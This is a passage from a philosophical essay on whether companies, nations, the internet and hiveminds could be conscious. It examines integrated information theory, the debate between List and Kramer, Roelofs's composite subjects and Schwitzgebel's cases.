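| Division | EI(B→A) + EI(A→B) | Units in the smaller part | Result of step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from the other three (four ways) | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 1 | 2 |
| Two neighbours from the other two (two ways) | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 2 | 1 |
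| Units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4 (one way) | 2 + 2 = 4 bits | 2 | 2 |

Separating two neighbours from the other two gives the lowest result. For example, if A is units 1 and 2 and B is units 3 and 4, A's next state depends on B only through unit 4, which contributes one bit. B's next state depends on A only through unit 2, which also contributes one bit, so Φ = 2 bits.

In both systems, every unit copies one other unit at every step, so the same amount of information moves. They differ in Φ only because their connections are arranged differently. Adding units doesn't necessarily raise Φ either. If we cut a ring of a million units in half, still only one bit crosses in each direction, so its Φ is also 2 bits. We therefore can't determine the country's Φ from Schwitzgebel's estimate of how much information Americans exchange, because it measures total traffic rather than traffic across the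 weakest link.

The evidence that Φ is related to experience comes from brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently doesn't produce experience, and researchers think its organisation gives it much less integration. Tononi and Koch also describe experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response. The response is widespread and complex in conscious people, but stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. An index of this complexity was high in every conscious person tested and fell distinctly when people lost consciousness. The index isn't Φ, and its success in brains doesn't show that it would work for companies.

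### Would an organisation have a high Φ?

List thinks organisations have a Φ above zero, but far below that of a mouse's brain. He gives three reasons, and Kramer replies to each in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

The first is that we can divide most large organisations into units whose members depend more on one another than on other units. Kramer accepts that a company's public relations office depends little on what human resources is doing on an ordinary day. But he argues that when the company acts as a whole, it combines information from all its departments, much as the brain combines the work of areas that handle separate tasks. Smaller groups may be harder to divide. For example, the soldiers in a platoon in battle constantly tell one another where the enemy is and how many supplies are left.

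List's second reason is that an organisation's central body, such as a board of directors, would keep working in a fairly orderly way if a random process replaced some of its members. The others would still respond rationally and follow procedure. Kramer doubts this even for boards and thinks it is clearly false for a tennis doubles pair. If one player moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court and would play quite differently.

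The third reason is Chalmers's suggestion that a group's members do most of the cognitive work. Kramer responds with the example of what psychologists call transactive memory, in which long-term partners rely on each other to remember certain things. He also mentions brainstorming, where the useful result often links ideas from different people.

Kramer's examples show that some groups depend heavily on interaction, but not that they have a high Φ. Suppose the units are the neurons of the two tennis players, and each player has the same number. In List's formula, Φ for the pair can't be higher than the influence that crosses the division between the players, and each player can influence the other only through what the other sees, hears and feels. A division through the middle of one player's cortex would presumably cut off much more influence. So the pair can play as a team and still have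 a low Φ compared with either brain.

Kramer tries to avoid this result by considering only the information relevant to the group's task. But Φ is a physical measure that doesn't depend on what a group is trying to do. A theory that counted only task-relevant information would be a different theory and would need its own evidence.

Kramer is right that List's reasons don't rule out every possible group, and List agrees, since he allows that a group in science fiction might have a high Φ. They disagree about existing groups. List has the better case on these, although his figure for organisations is a judgment rather than a calculation.

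Kramer also gives the example of a group that could know the most common age among its members even though no member knows it, since each knows only their own age. But as long as nobody has collected the ages, the group can't use this fact, just as the web can't use a page that nobody has requested. If the secretary counts the ages, one member knows the answer. A better example would be a company whose software worked out the most common age and adjusted the pension plan without anybody reading the result. The company might then be aware of something that no person was aware of, but this would be awareness in List's sense, which he already grants.

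If groups have experiences, Kramer expects them to be unlike ours and to depend on the group's task. A company might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon might see and hear through its soldiers, because they have to tell one another about what they see and hear, but it probably wouldn't have a sense of touch. If one soldier heard a loud noise and another heard nothing, he thinks the platoon would hear the noise, because it needs to respond.

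For a platoon to have an experience made up of its soldiers' experiences, those experiences would have to contribute to one further point of view. The philosopher Sam Coleman argues that they can't. If one person sees only red and another sees only blue, a subject who saw both colours would have neither of the original experiences, because each was of one colour and nothing else. Kramer replies that the experiences can change as they become part of the group's experience while staying the same for the individuals. That may remove the contradiction, but it also suggests that the platoon's experience would be something new that the soldiers cause. Kramer would still have to explain how talking over a radio produces it.

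### Aaronson's objection and the current theory

Aaronson, from whom List borrowed the theory's formula, doesn't accept the theory. He described a possible system that would have an enormous Φ even though it only carried out a difficult but mechanical calculation. The example in *Giulio Tononi and Me* is a circuit that corrects errors in data. If the circuit were large enough, the theory would seem to imply that it was far more conscious than a person. Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page rebuttal that defended the idea of a conscious grid.

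Aaronson's circuit suggests that a high Φ isn't sufficient for a high level of experience. List's argument survives this objection because it only requires that a high Φ is necessary. But a defender of an access-based theory can reject that claim too. If a group had a working global workspace but a low Φ, workspace theory would predict experience, while List's principle would predict almost none. The magnetic-pulse experiments don't favour either prediction, because access and integration tend to disappear together in a healthy brain.

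The theory has also changed. List's formula measures information as Shannon did, by the uncertainty it removes. *What Is Consciousness?*, which compares integrated information theory with a rival approach, explains that information in the theory now means the power of a system's parts to make a difference to the system itself. A calculation therefore starts from the system's actual state and covers both its possible causes and its possible effects. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, the current version also separates two quantities. System integrated information (φₛ) measures how far the system as a whole is irreducible to its parts, while structure integrated information (Φ) concerns the structure of causes and effects within it.

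The current version therefore wouldn't give the figure of 2 bits for the ring. List's first reason probably still applies, since the theory still uses the division that makes the least difference. But according to the review, the theory isn't computational, so researchers couldn't calculate its result for a company from an organisation chart alone. They would need to know how the people, telephones and computers physically affect one another.

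### Koch on the internet

Before List wrote his paper, Koch had used similar ideas to reach a very different conclusion about the internet. In 2012 he told *The Atlantic* that a conscious internet was possible in principle. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that, depending on the state of its transistors, "it might feel sad one day and happy another day". According to Science 2.0, he told Slate that year that the internet might already "feel like something", though it might lack our survival instincts because it hadn't evolved as we did.

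Koch was more hesitant in a 2013 interview with the journalist Brandon Keim for *Wired*, which arclein (2013) reproduces. He put the number of computers on the internet at about 10 billion, each with a couple of billion transistors. That makes at least 10^19 transistors, about 10,000 times the number of synapses in a human brain. When asked whether the internet could be conscious, he answered, "It's difficult to say right now." He explained that the answer depended on how integrated the internet was, and that its computers exchange packets and switch rapidly between connections, whereas the parts of a brain are connected all the time.

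The hesitation was justified, because we can infer very little about Φ from the number of transistors. List's formula would give a ring of 10^19 units 2 bits, the same as a ring of four. Koch gave a better test in the same interview when Keim asked about forests. Per Square Mile's *A Neuroscientist’s Radical Theory of How Networks Become Conscious* (2013) quotes him as saying that the question is how richly each tree is integrated internally compared with the causal interactions between trees. We can ask the same about computers and the network that connects them, or about users and their conversations.

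Koch's later work is harder to reconcile with a conscious internet. In 2014, he and Tononi applied the exclusion postulate to the United States. Under the same postulate, the web, even without its users, would have experience only if it had a higher Φ than every system that overlaps with it, including each of its own computers. By the time of Koch's book *Then I Am Myself the World*, Nautilus listed the conscious internet among the speculative ideas he had "toyed with".

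Koch's claims were always about experience. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, an extract from his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself* published in The MIT Press Reader, he says he uses "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably because he doesn't find the distinction helpful. So his early remarks don't support the more modest claim that the internet has access consciousness, and his later theory doesn't count against it.

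### What experience has to do with corporate rights

List uses the difference between awareness and experience to defend an earlier claim about companies. In a 2011 book, he and Pettit argued that we should hold companies responsible for what they do, such as an oil company for its spills, but shouldn't give them the same rights as people. Critics asked how this could be fair when List and Pettit define agency in the same way for both. List now suggests that the relevant difference is that people have experiences and companies don't. If only beings that can have experiences matter morally for their own sake, companies have rights only when those rights protect people or serve their interests.

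Some corporate rights, such as the right to make contracts, easily meet this standard. Free speech is more controversial. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that some free-speech rights apply to corporations, which limited the government's power to restrict their political spending. List thinks that a company has a weaker claim to unrestricted free speech than a person because it isn't conscious. The Court could still be right under this view, because someone could argue that corporate speech benefits a company's members or the voters who hear it. But the view rules out defending the right as something owed to the company itself.

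List also holds that companies are responsible for what they do, which may be harder to maintain if they have no experience. According to Kramer, the philosopher Baddorf argues that groups have no minds because they aren't conscious, and so can't be accountable for anything. Kramer accepts this reasoning except for the claim that groups aren't conscious, and the argument is one of his reasons for defending group experience. But Björnsson and Hess, cited by Overgaard and Salice, argue that a group can be a moral agent if it has states that function like guilt and similar attitudes. If so, an oil company could be responsible for a spill without feeling anything about it, and still have no right to free speech for its own sake.

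## Group agents, hiveminds and the reply to the argument

A hivemind is a single subject with one stream of experience that arises from many connected members. The experience has to depend on the connections among the members, so a country whose king did all the thinking would not be a hivemind, even if everyone obeyed him. The members may or may not also have experiences of their own. An oil company that is responsible for a spill but feels nothing about it is a group agent but not a hivemind.

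Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" differently. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that it might be good to join something like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other people into a collective. In the paper's broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members form a further agent of some moral significance, so couples, teams and companies already qualify. In its narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective and can't be recovered as separate beings. The broad sense includes many group agents that may feel nothing, and the narrow sense excludes any group that has experiences while its members keep their own.

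Danaher and Petersen also distinguish two kinds of unity. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, aims and deliberation, and phenomenological unity to the extent that they see, hear or feel the same thing. Danaher and Petersen think sharing photos and videos on social media plausibly increases phenomenological unity. But two people who watch the same video still have two experiences, however similar, whereas in a hivemind a single subject has the experience.

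| | Human group agent | Hivemind |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of experience | The members have their own; the definition requires none for the group | One stream that belongs to the whole |
| Sharing of information | Slow and selective, through reports, meetings and records | Fast for a system of its kind, and full enough for the parts to work on a content together |
| Members' minds | Separate; a member can privately reject the group's view | May survive, merge, or never have existed |
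| What settles the whole's view | A procedure or spokesperson that the members accept | The interaction of the parts, as in a brain |

Only the first row follows from the definition of a hivemind. The other three rows describe what we would expect to find in one, and they are evidence about the first row only if something connects them to experience.

### From shared alarm to an extra stream

Schwitzgebel's blog post of 2 May 2019, *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, ranks claims about group consciousness by how radical they are and names them after ice cream flavours. In the mildest, vanilla, a group has an experience if enough of its members have it. For example, when the lead actor collapses on stage, the audience felt alarmed if enough people in it did. This involves no stream of experience beyond those of the individual people.

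The view at the other end, "Chunky Monkey with Extra Nuts", is that the group has its own stream in addition to those of its members. A group of N members then contains N + 1 streams, or about 300 million plus one for the United States. The extra stream might include experiences that no citizen has or could imagine. Schwitzgebel adds that this sum assumes streams are discrete and countable, which they might not be.

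Schwitzgebel looks for a position in between, which he calls strawberry, and asks whether Pettit has found it. Pettit compares a group agent to a statue, which consists only of molecules but is not the same as a mere set of them. Schwitzgebel thinks the comparison is slightly too simple, because a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, as the engineering committee does when it declares the protocol secure, affordable and compatible. He then asks what makes such a view conscious. If it is conscious because the engineers consciously accept it as the committee's view, all the experience is theirs, and Pettit has only supplied a more complicated rule for crediting some of it to the committee. If the engineers' interactions produce an experience that none of them has, Pettit is close to the radical end of the scale, which is presumably not what he wants. In the comments, Schwitzgebel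 settles on "strawberry-verging-on-vanilla".

That remark was a reply to the philosopher Michael Schmitz, who doubted that an extra stream of consciousness would be the group's. Schmitz thinks that groups essentially have many minds, whose owners experience themselves as one subject among others, so an extra stream would belong to an additional individual. This is a fair description of a hivemind, which might have no more sense of being a group than you have of being a collection of neurons.

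### Experiences made of experiences

Another commenter was Luke Roelofs, whose book *Combining Minds* (2019) asks whether several people could organise themselves into a single conscious mind that contains theirs as parts. Roelofs proposed another flavour of view, "hazelnut", on which a group can literally be conscious, but its experience consists only of its members' experiences in certain relations.

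In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs begins with a more familiar whole and part. It is natural to say that both you, the whole organism, and your brain are conscious. Yet there is only one stream of consciousness, because you share your brain's experiences. The solar system also contains your brain but doesn't share them. Roelofs's explanation is that your brain responds to what happens to you and controls how you behave, but has almost no effect on the solar system. On this view, a whole shares an experience of one of its parts to the extent that the experience is sensitive to what happens in the rest of the whole, helps to control it, and is coordinated with it.

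Roelofs then imagines a body with one brain in its head and another in its foot. If the two brains run the body together, the body has both sets of experiences. The two brains and the body are three subjects, but the body has no experiences beyond those of the brains. So N conscious members can make N + 1 subjects without adding a stream of experience, whereas Schwitzgebel's most radical flavour adds both a subject and a stream.

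The two-brained body still lacks the unity that your experiences have. Roelofs points out that two well-trained people could jointly control a single robot very smoothly without their experiences being any more unified than in ordinary social life. Roelofs calls the missing relation "phenomenal binding", admits that this is a label for ignorance, and suggests that the relation's physical side may be something like the integration of information. A group could therefore inherit all its members' experiences under Roelofs's principle and still not be a hivemind.

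Roelofs argues that Block's nation of China would be conscious but leaves the question open for real nations. According to Schwitzgebel's 2021 review of Roelofs's *Combining Minds*, the book suggests that companies and nations may be too diffuse to be conscious if consciousness requires some threshold of integration. Roelofs prefers panpsychism, the view that even electrons have experience. On that view a company would have experience too, but it would be a highly indeterminate blend of many people's conflicting experiences.

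It is hard to see how the citizens' experiences could compose the nation's in Block's case. The nation is supposed to have your experiences, such as the taste of coffee, while its citizens may mainly feel bored with their radios. Roelofs accepts that the two can differ completely. The nation wouldn't notice what its experience is made of, because it has little access to the fine detail, and each citizen would know only one small constituent. This explains why nobody would detect the composition, but not how boredom could add up to the taste of coffee. Kramer acknowledges that anyone who defends group experience faces much the same "combination problem" as panpsychists do.

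### Aleph and the robots

Both Schwitzgebel's sum and Roelofs's assume that the number of members is clear. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe a system in which that number may be unclear, based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet, in constant contact with ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots working on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that such machines can be conscious and that their consciousness depends on how they process information.

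Four versions of the system seem easy to count:

- The robots only send raw camera and microphone feeds, and Aleph does all the thinking. There is one mind.
- The robots do all the thinking, and Aleph only relays signals. There are 200 minds.
- Aleph and the robots all think, but they exchange thin messages, which the receiver has to process substantially before they affect its opinions or behaviour. There are 201 minds.
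- The signals are "swift and thick" and go directly to the centres that control thought and movement, so that it hardly matters whether a piece of processing takes place in Aleph or in a robot. There is one mind, spread over 201 places.

The interesting cases lie between thin messages and thick signals. Suppose Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots judge that 50% are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure, or it might take a weighted average:

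50% × 16/20 + 70% × 4/20 = 54%.

It sends the result back, and the four dissenters either accept it or compromise. Robot A1 then forms a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower, while a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another arrives from Aleph. The stronger plan wins, regardless of its source. We could describe this as a commander consulting her troops or as one mind resolving its ambivalence. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that in some versions of the case neither description is determinately correct. There would then be no fact about whether Aleph is communicating with someone else or introspecting when it asks a robot what the robot sees.

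They argue for this by imagining that engineers gradually connect 201 separate minds until there is only one. If the number of minds is always exact, it must change at some precise step. The way the system works might also change suddenly at that step, as when water freezes, but there is no reason to expect this in every possible system. Without such a sudden change, the number of minds would change while the system worked almost exactly as before.

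Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue against that second possibility with another case. All 200 robots share a processing box that gives each of them the same 999,999 experiences, and each robot has one experience of its own, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A prankster flips a switch that turns the private experiences off and on. If the 200 minds merge when the private experiences go off and separate when they come back on, a tiny change in experience brings an enormous change in the number of minds. If there are 200 minds throughout, then while the private experiences are off, they all have identical experiences from the same processors, and it is unclear what makes them 200 minds.

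The argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks, as most access theorists do, that functional connections determine how many minds there are. Someone who thinks experience is a further fact beyond those connections can accept the sudden jump, but only by separating experience from everything else that psychology studies.

If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, there is no sharp line between a group agent whose members talk a lot and a hivemind. They suggest that consciousness might fade gradually from the United States through Luxembourg to Delaware, so we wouldn't have to say exactly where it stops. A company whose staff email one another is still clearly far from being a hivemind.

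Counting agents is different from counting conscious subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count the minds in language models, distinguishes a criterion based on coherent desires or values from one based on consciousness. A company with two thousand employees may count as an additional agent under the first criterion, but it may not add a conscious subject under the second.

### The reply

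A defender of an access-based theory can use the difference between group agents and hiveminds to answer the reductio:

1. Distributed systems that meet the access criteria are at most group agents.
2. A group agent's access to information runs through its procedures and the separate minds of its members.
3. Only a hivemind's experience would be absurd.
4. Therefore, the access-based theory implies nothing absurd.

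The reply has some appeal because it explains why a conscious internet sounds ridiculous. People imagine a giant mind that wakes up and has moods, but the theory may imply only that some organisation keeps track of facts and acts on them. The words "at most" in the first premise allow for systems that are not even agents. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* defends a sceptical view of this kind, arguing that when people pool their knowledge and skills to solve a problem, we have no reason to credit the group with cognitive processes of its own, except in a "Pickwickian sense" that stretches the words.

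A company fits the reply well. Suppose an engineer at a car maker discovers that a brake part cracks in cold weather. She writes a report, a manager checks it, the board votes for a recall, and a spokesperson announces it. The company has used the information in reasoning, action and speech. But at every stage somebody had to read, understand and believe the report, and a director who voted against the recall may still think the brakes are fine. It is not absurd to say that the company knows about the brakes. Engel and Malone speculate that it might be useful to think of corporations as consciously maximising profit, since they often do so more efficiently than individuals. If this is useful, it is probably because the company has that aim, whether or not it feels anything.

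The reply is easy to make for an online encyclopedia. Its community is at best a partial group agent, so the example doesn't threaten the first premise. But it is doubtful that the community meets the access criteria, since editors can correct a composer's birth year in two articles while a third keeps the wrong one. If it doesn't meet them, the theory's defenders don't need the reply here.

The antheads are a harder case for the argument. They are distributed systems, and they meet the criteria as well as we do. Schwitzgebel describes their insects as exchanging information so efficiently that one can respond to the effects of a single nerve impulse in its neighbour. The insects sometimes leave the body through the mouth, and when they come back together, the anthead can report what it was thinking on the way and describes the sensation as free and airy. If we take such reports at face value,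 the antheads are hiveminds and the first premise is false of them, so a defender has to limit that premise to systems that actually exist.

The third premise also needs correcting. It should say that it would be absurd to regard any *existing* distributed system as a hivemind. Crediting the internet or a car maker with a single stream of experience seems absurd because they give no sign of having one. Experience in an anthead doesn't seem absurd, at least to someone who has had a conversation with one about Shakespeare. The reply then depends on showing that the access-based theory doesn't imply that any existing distributed system is a hivemind.

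### Why the label is not enough

Being a group agent does not rule out having experiences. In Schwitzgebel's example, the United States is meant to be both an agent and a subject of experience.

The second premise doesn't close this gap. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that Americans' minds have merged, and adding a group stream of consciousness to N individual ones would leave each citizen's mind intact. Roelofs likewise thinks that our being conscious doesn't prevent a system we compose from being conscious. Access that runs through parts isn't special either, since access in a brain also runs through parts. The defender must show that a system has no experience before calling it "at most" a group agent. List's argument that it has none relies on integrated information, which an access theorist need not accept.

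The other difficulty depends on whether the theory describes experience or only access. If it describes only access, the reply is unnecessary. But according to Chandaria and colleagues, proponents of workspace theory hold that global availability is central to what we mean by conscious experience in practice. If access is enough for experience, a company with the right kind of access has experience, even if that access runs through committee meetings instead of neurons.

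A well-run company might have something like a workspace. Suppose its board's agenda has room for six items, and departments working in parallel compete to get their problems onto it. Urgent problems get priority, and the board's current concerns affect which others are included. The directors consider the items together, remove inconsistencies, carry unfinished business over to the next meeting, and send their decisions to every department. This comes much closer than anything on the internet to meeting the four conditions of parallel modules, competition, processing and broadcast. A theorist who thinks those conditions are enough for experience has to attribute experience to the company, even though it is a group agent.

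### A condition of unity

The theorist could add a condition that hiveminds meet and ordinary group agents don't. In his review of Roelofs, Schwitzgebel explains why most theories need some refinement of this kind. Almost any criterion of consciousness that an animal meets will probably also apply to some of the animal's parts and to some groups of animals. A theorist who wants to count only the animal must either tighten the criterion or deny that one conscious system can contain another.

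A condition that forbids conscious parts would exclude Block's colonist, whose body consists of tiny crewed spaceships. One that sets a minimum speed could exclude the slow-thinking antheads. Requiring coordination isn't enough, as Roelofs's two robot pilots show. The condition must also concern what the system does with information, because requiring living neurons, for example, would give up the idea that access is what makes a state conscious.

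Schwitzgebel and Nelson's contrast between thin messages and thick signals suggests a better candidate for the condition. The parts would have to use one another's contents directly, without first interpreting them and deciding whether to accept them, and the signals would have to be rich enough for many contents to shape a single process of reasoning and control. When you step back from an approaching car, the part of your brain that plans the step uses the car's position as vision supplies it, without first assessing whether there is a car. But in the company, a memo about the brakes has no effect on a factory manager who doesn't read it, and little on one who doesn't believe it.

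Both halves of the condition are necessary. A well-drilled platoon halts at a whistle without deliberating, but it fails the second half because the whistle conveys one command and leaves the soldiers' thoughts as separate as before. Routers fail it too, since they act on one another's announcements by fixed rules but an announcement contains little more than a route. Internet users fail the first half instead, because each viewer of a video has to interpret it and decide whether it is true.

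Theorists have some reason to adopt the condition apart from the wish to exclude companies. Danaher and Petersen quote the philosopher Paul Churchland, who said that the right hemisphere of the brain understands the left "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". Roelofs thinks the connections between the hemispheres, and those below the cortex, presumably do the unifying. A theorist could therefore claim to have based the condition on human brains. But nobody yet knows which feature of those connections matters, so the condition is only a reasonable guess.

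The condition would make the reply work for existing companies, countries and networks, but some access theorists may dislike its other consequences. Directness and richness come in degrees, so it could be indeterminate whether some systems have an experience of their own. Theorists who think that contents are either in the workspace or out of it would have to allow for such systems. Danaher and Petersen think technology may eventually let one brain receive another's sights, sounds and emotions without words. If two people linked themselves this way, the theory would predict that at some point they began to form a hivemind.

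The condition would not exclude Block's nation of China either. In that thought experiment, each of a billion citizens does the work of one neuron by responding to radio signals. The citizens don't need to know what the signals mean or believe anything, and together the signals carry as much information as those in your brain. A theorist who relied on this condition could deny that a car maker has experiences, but would have to agree with Roelofs about the nation of China.
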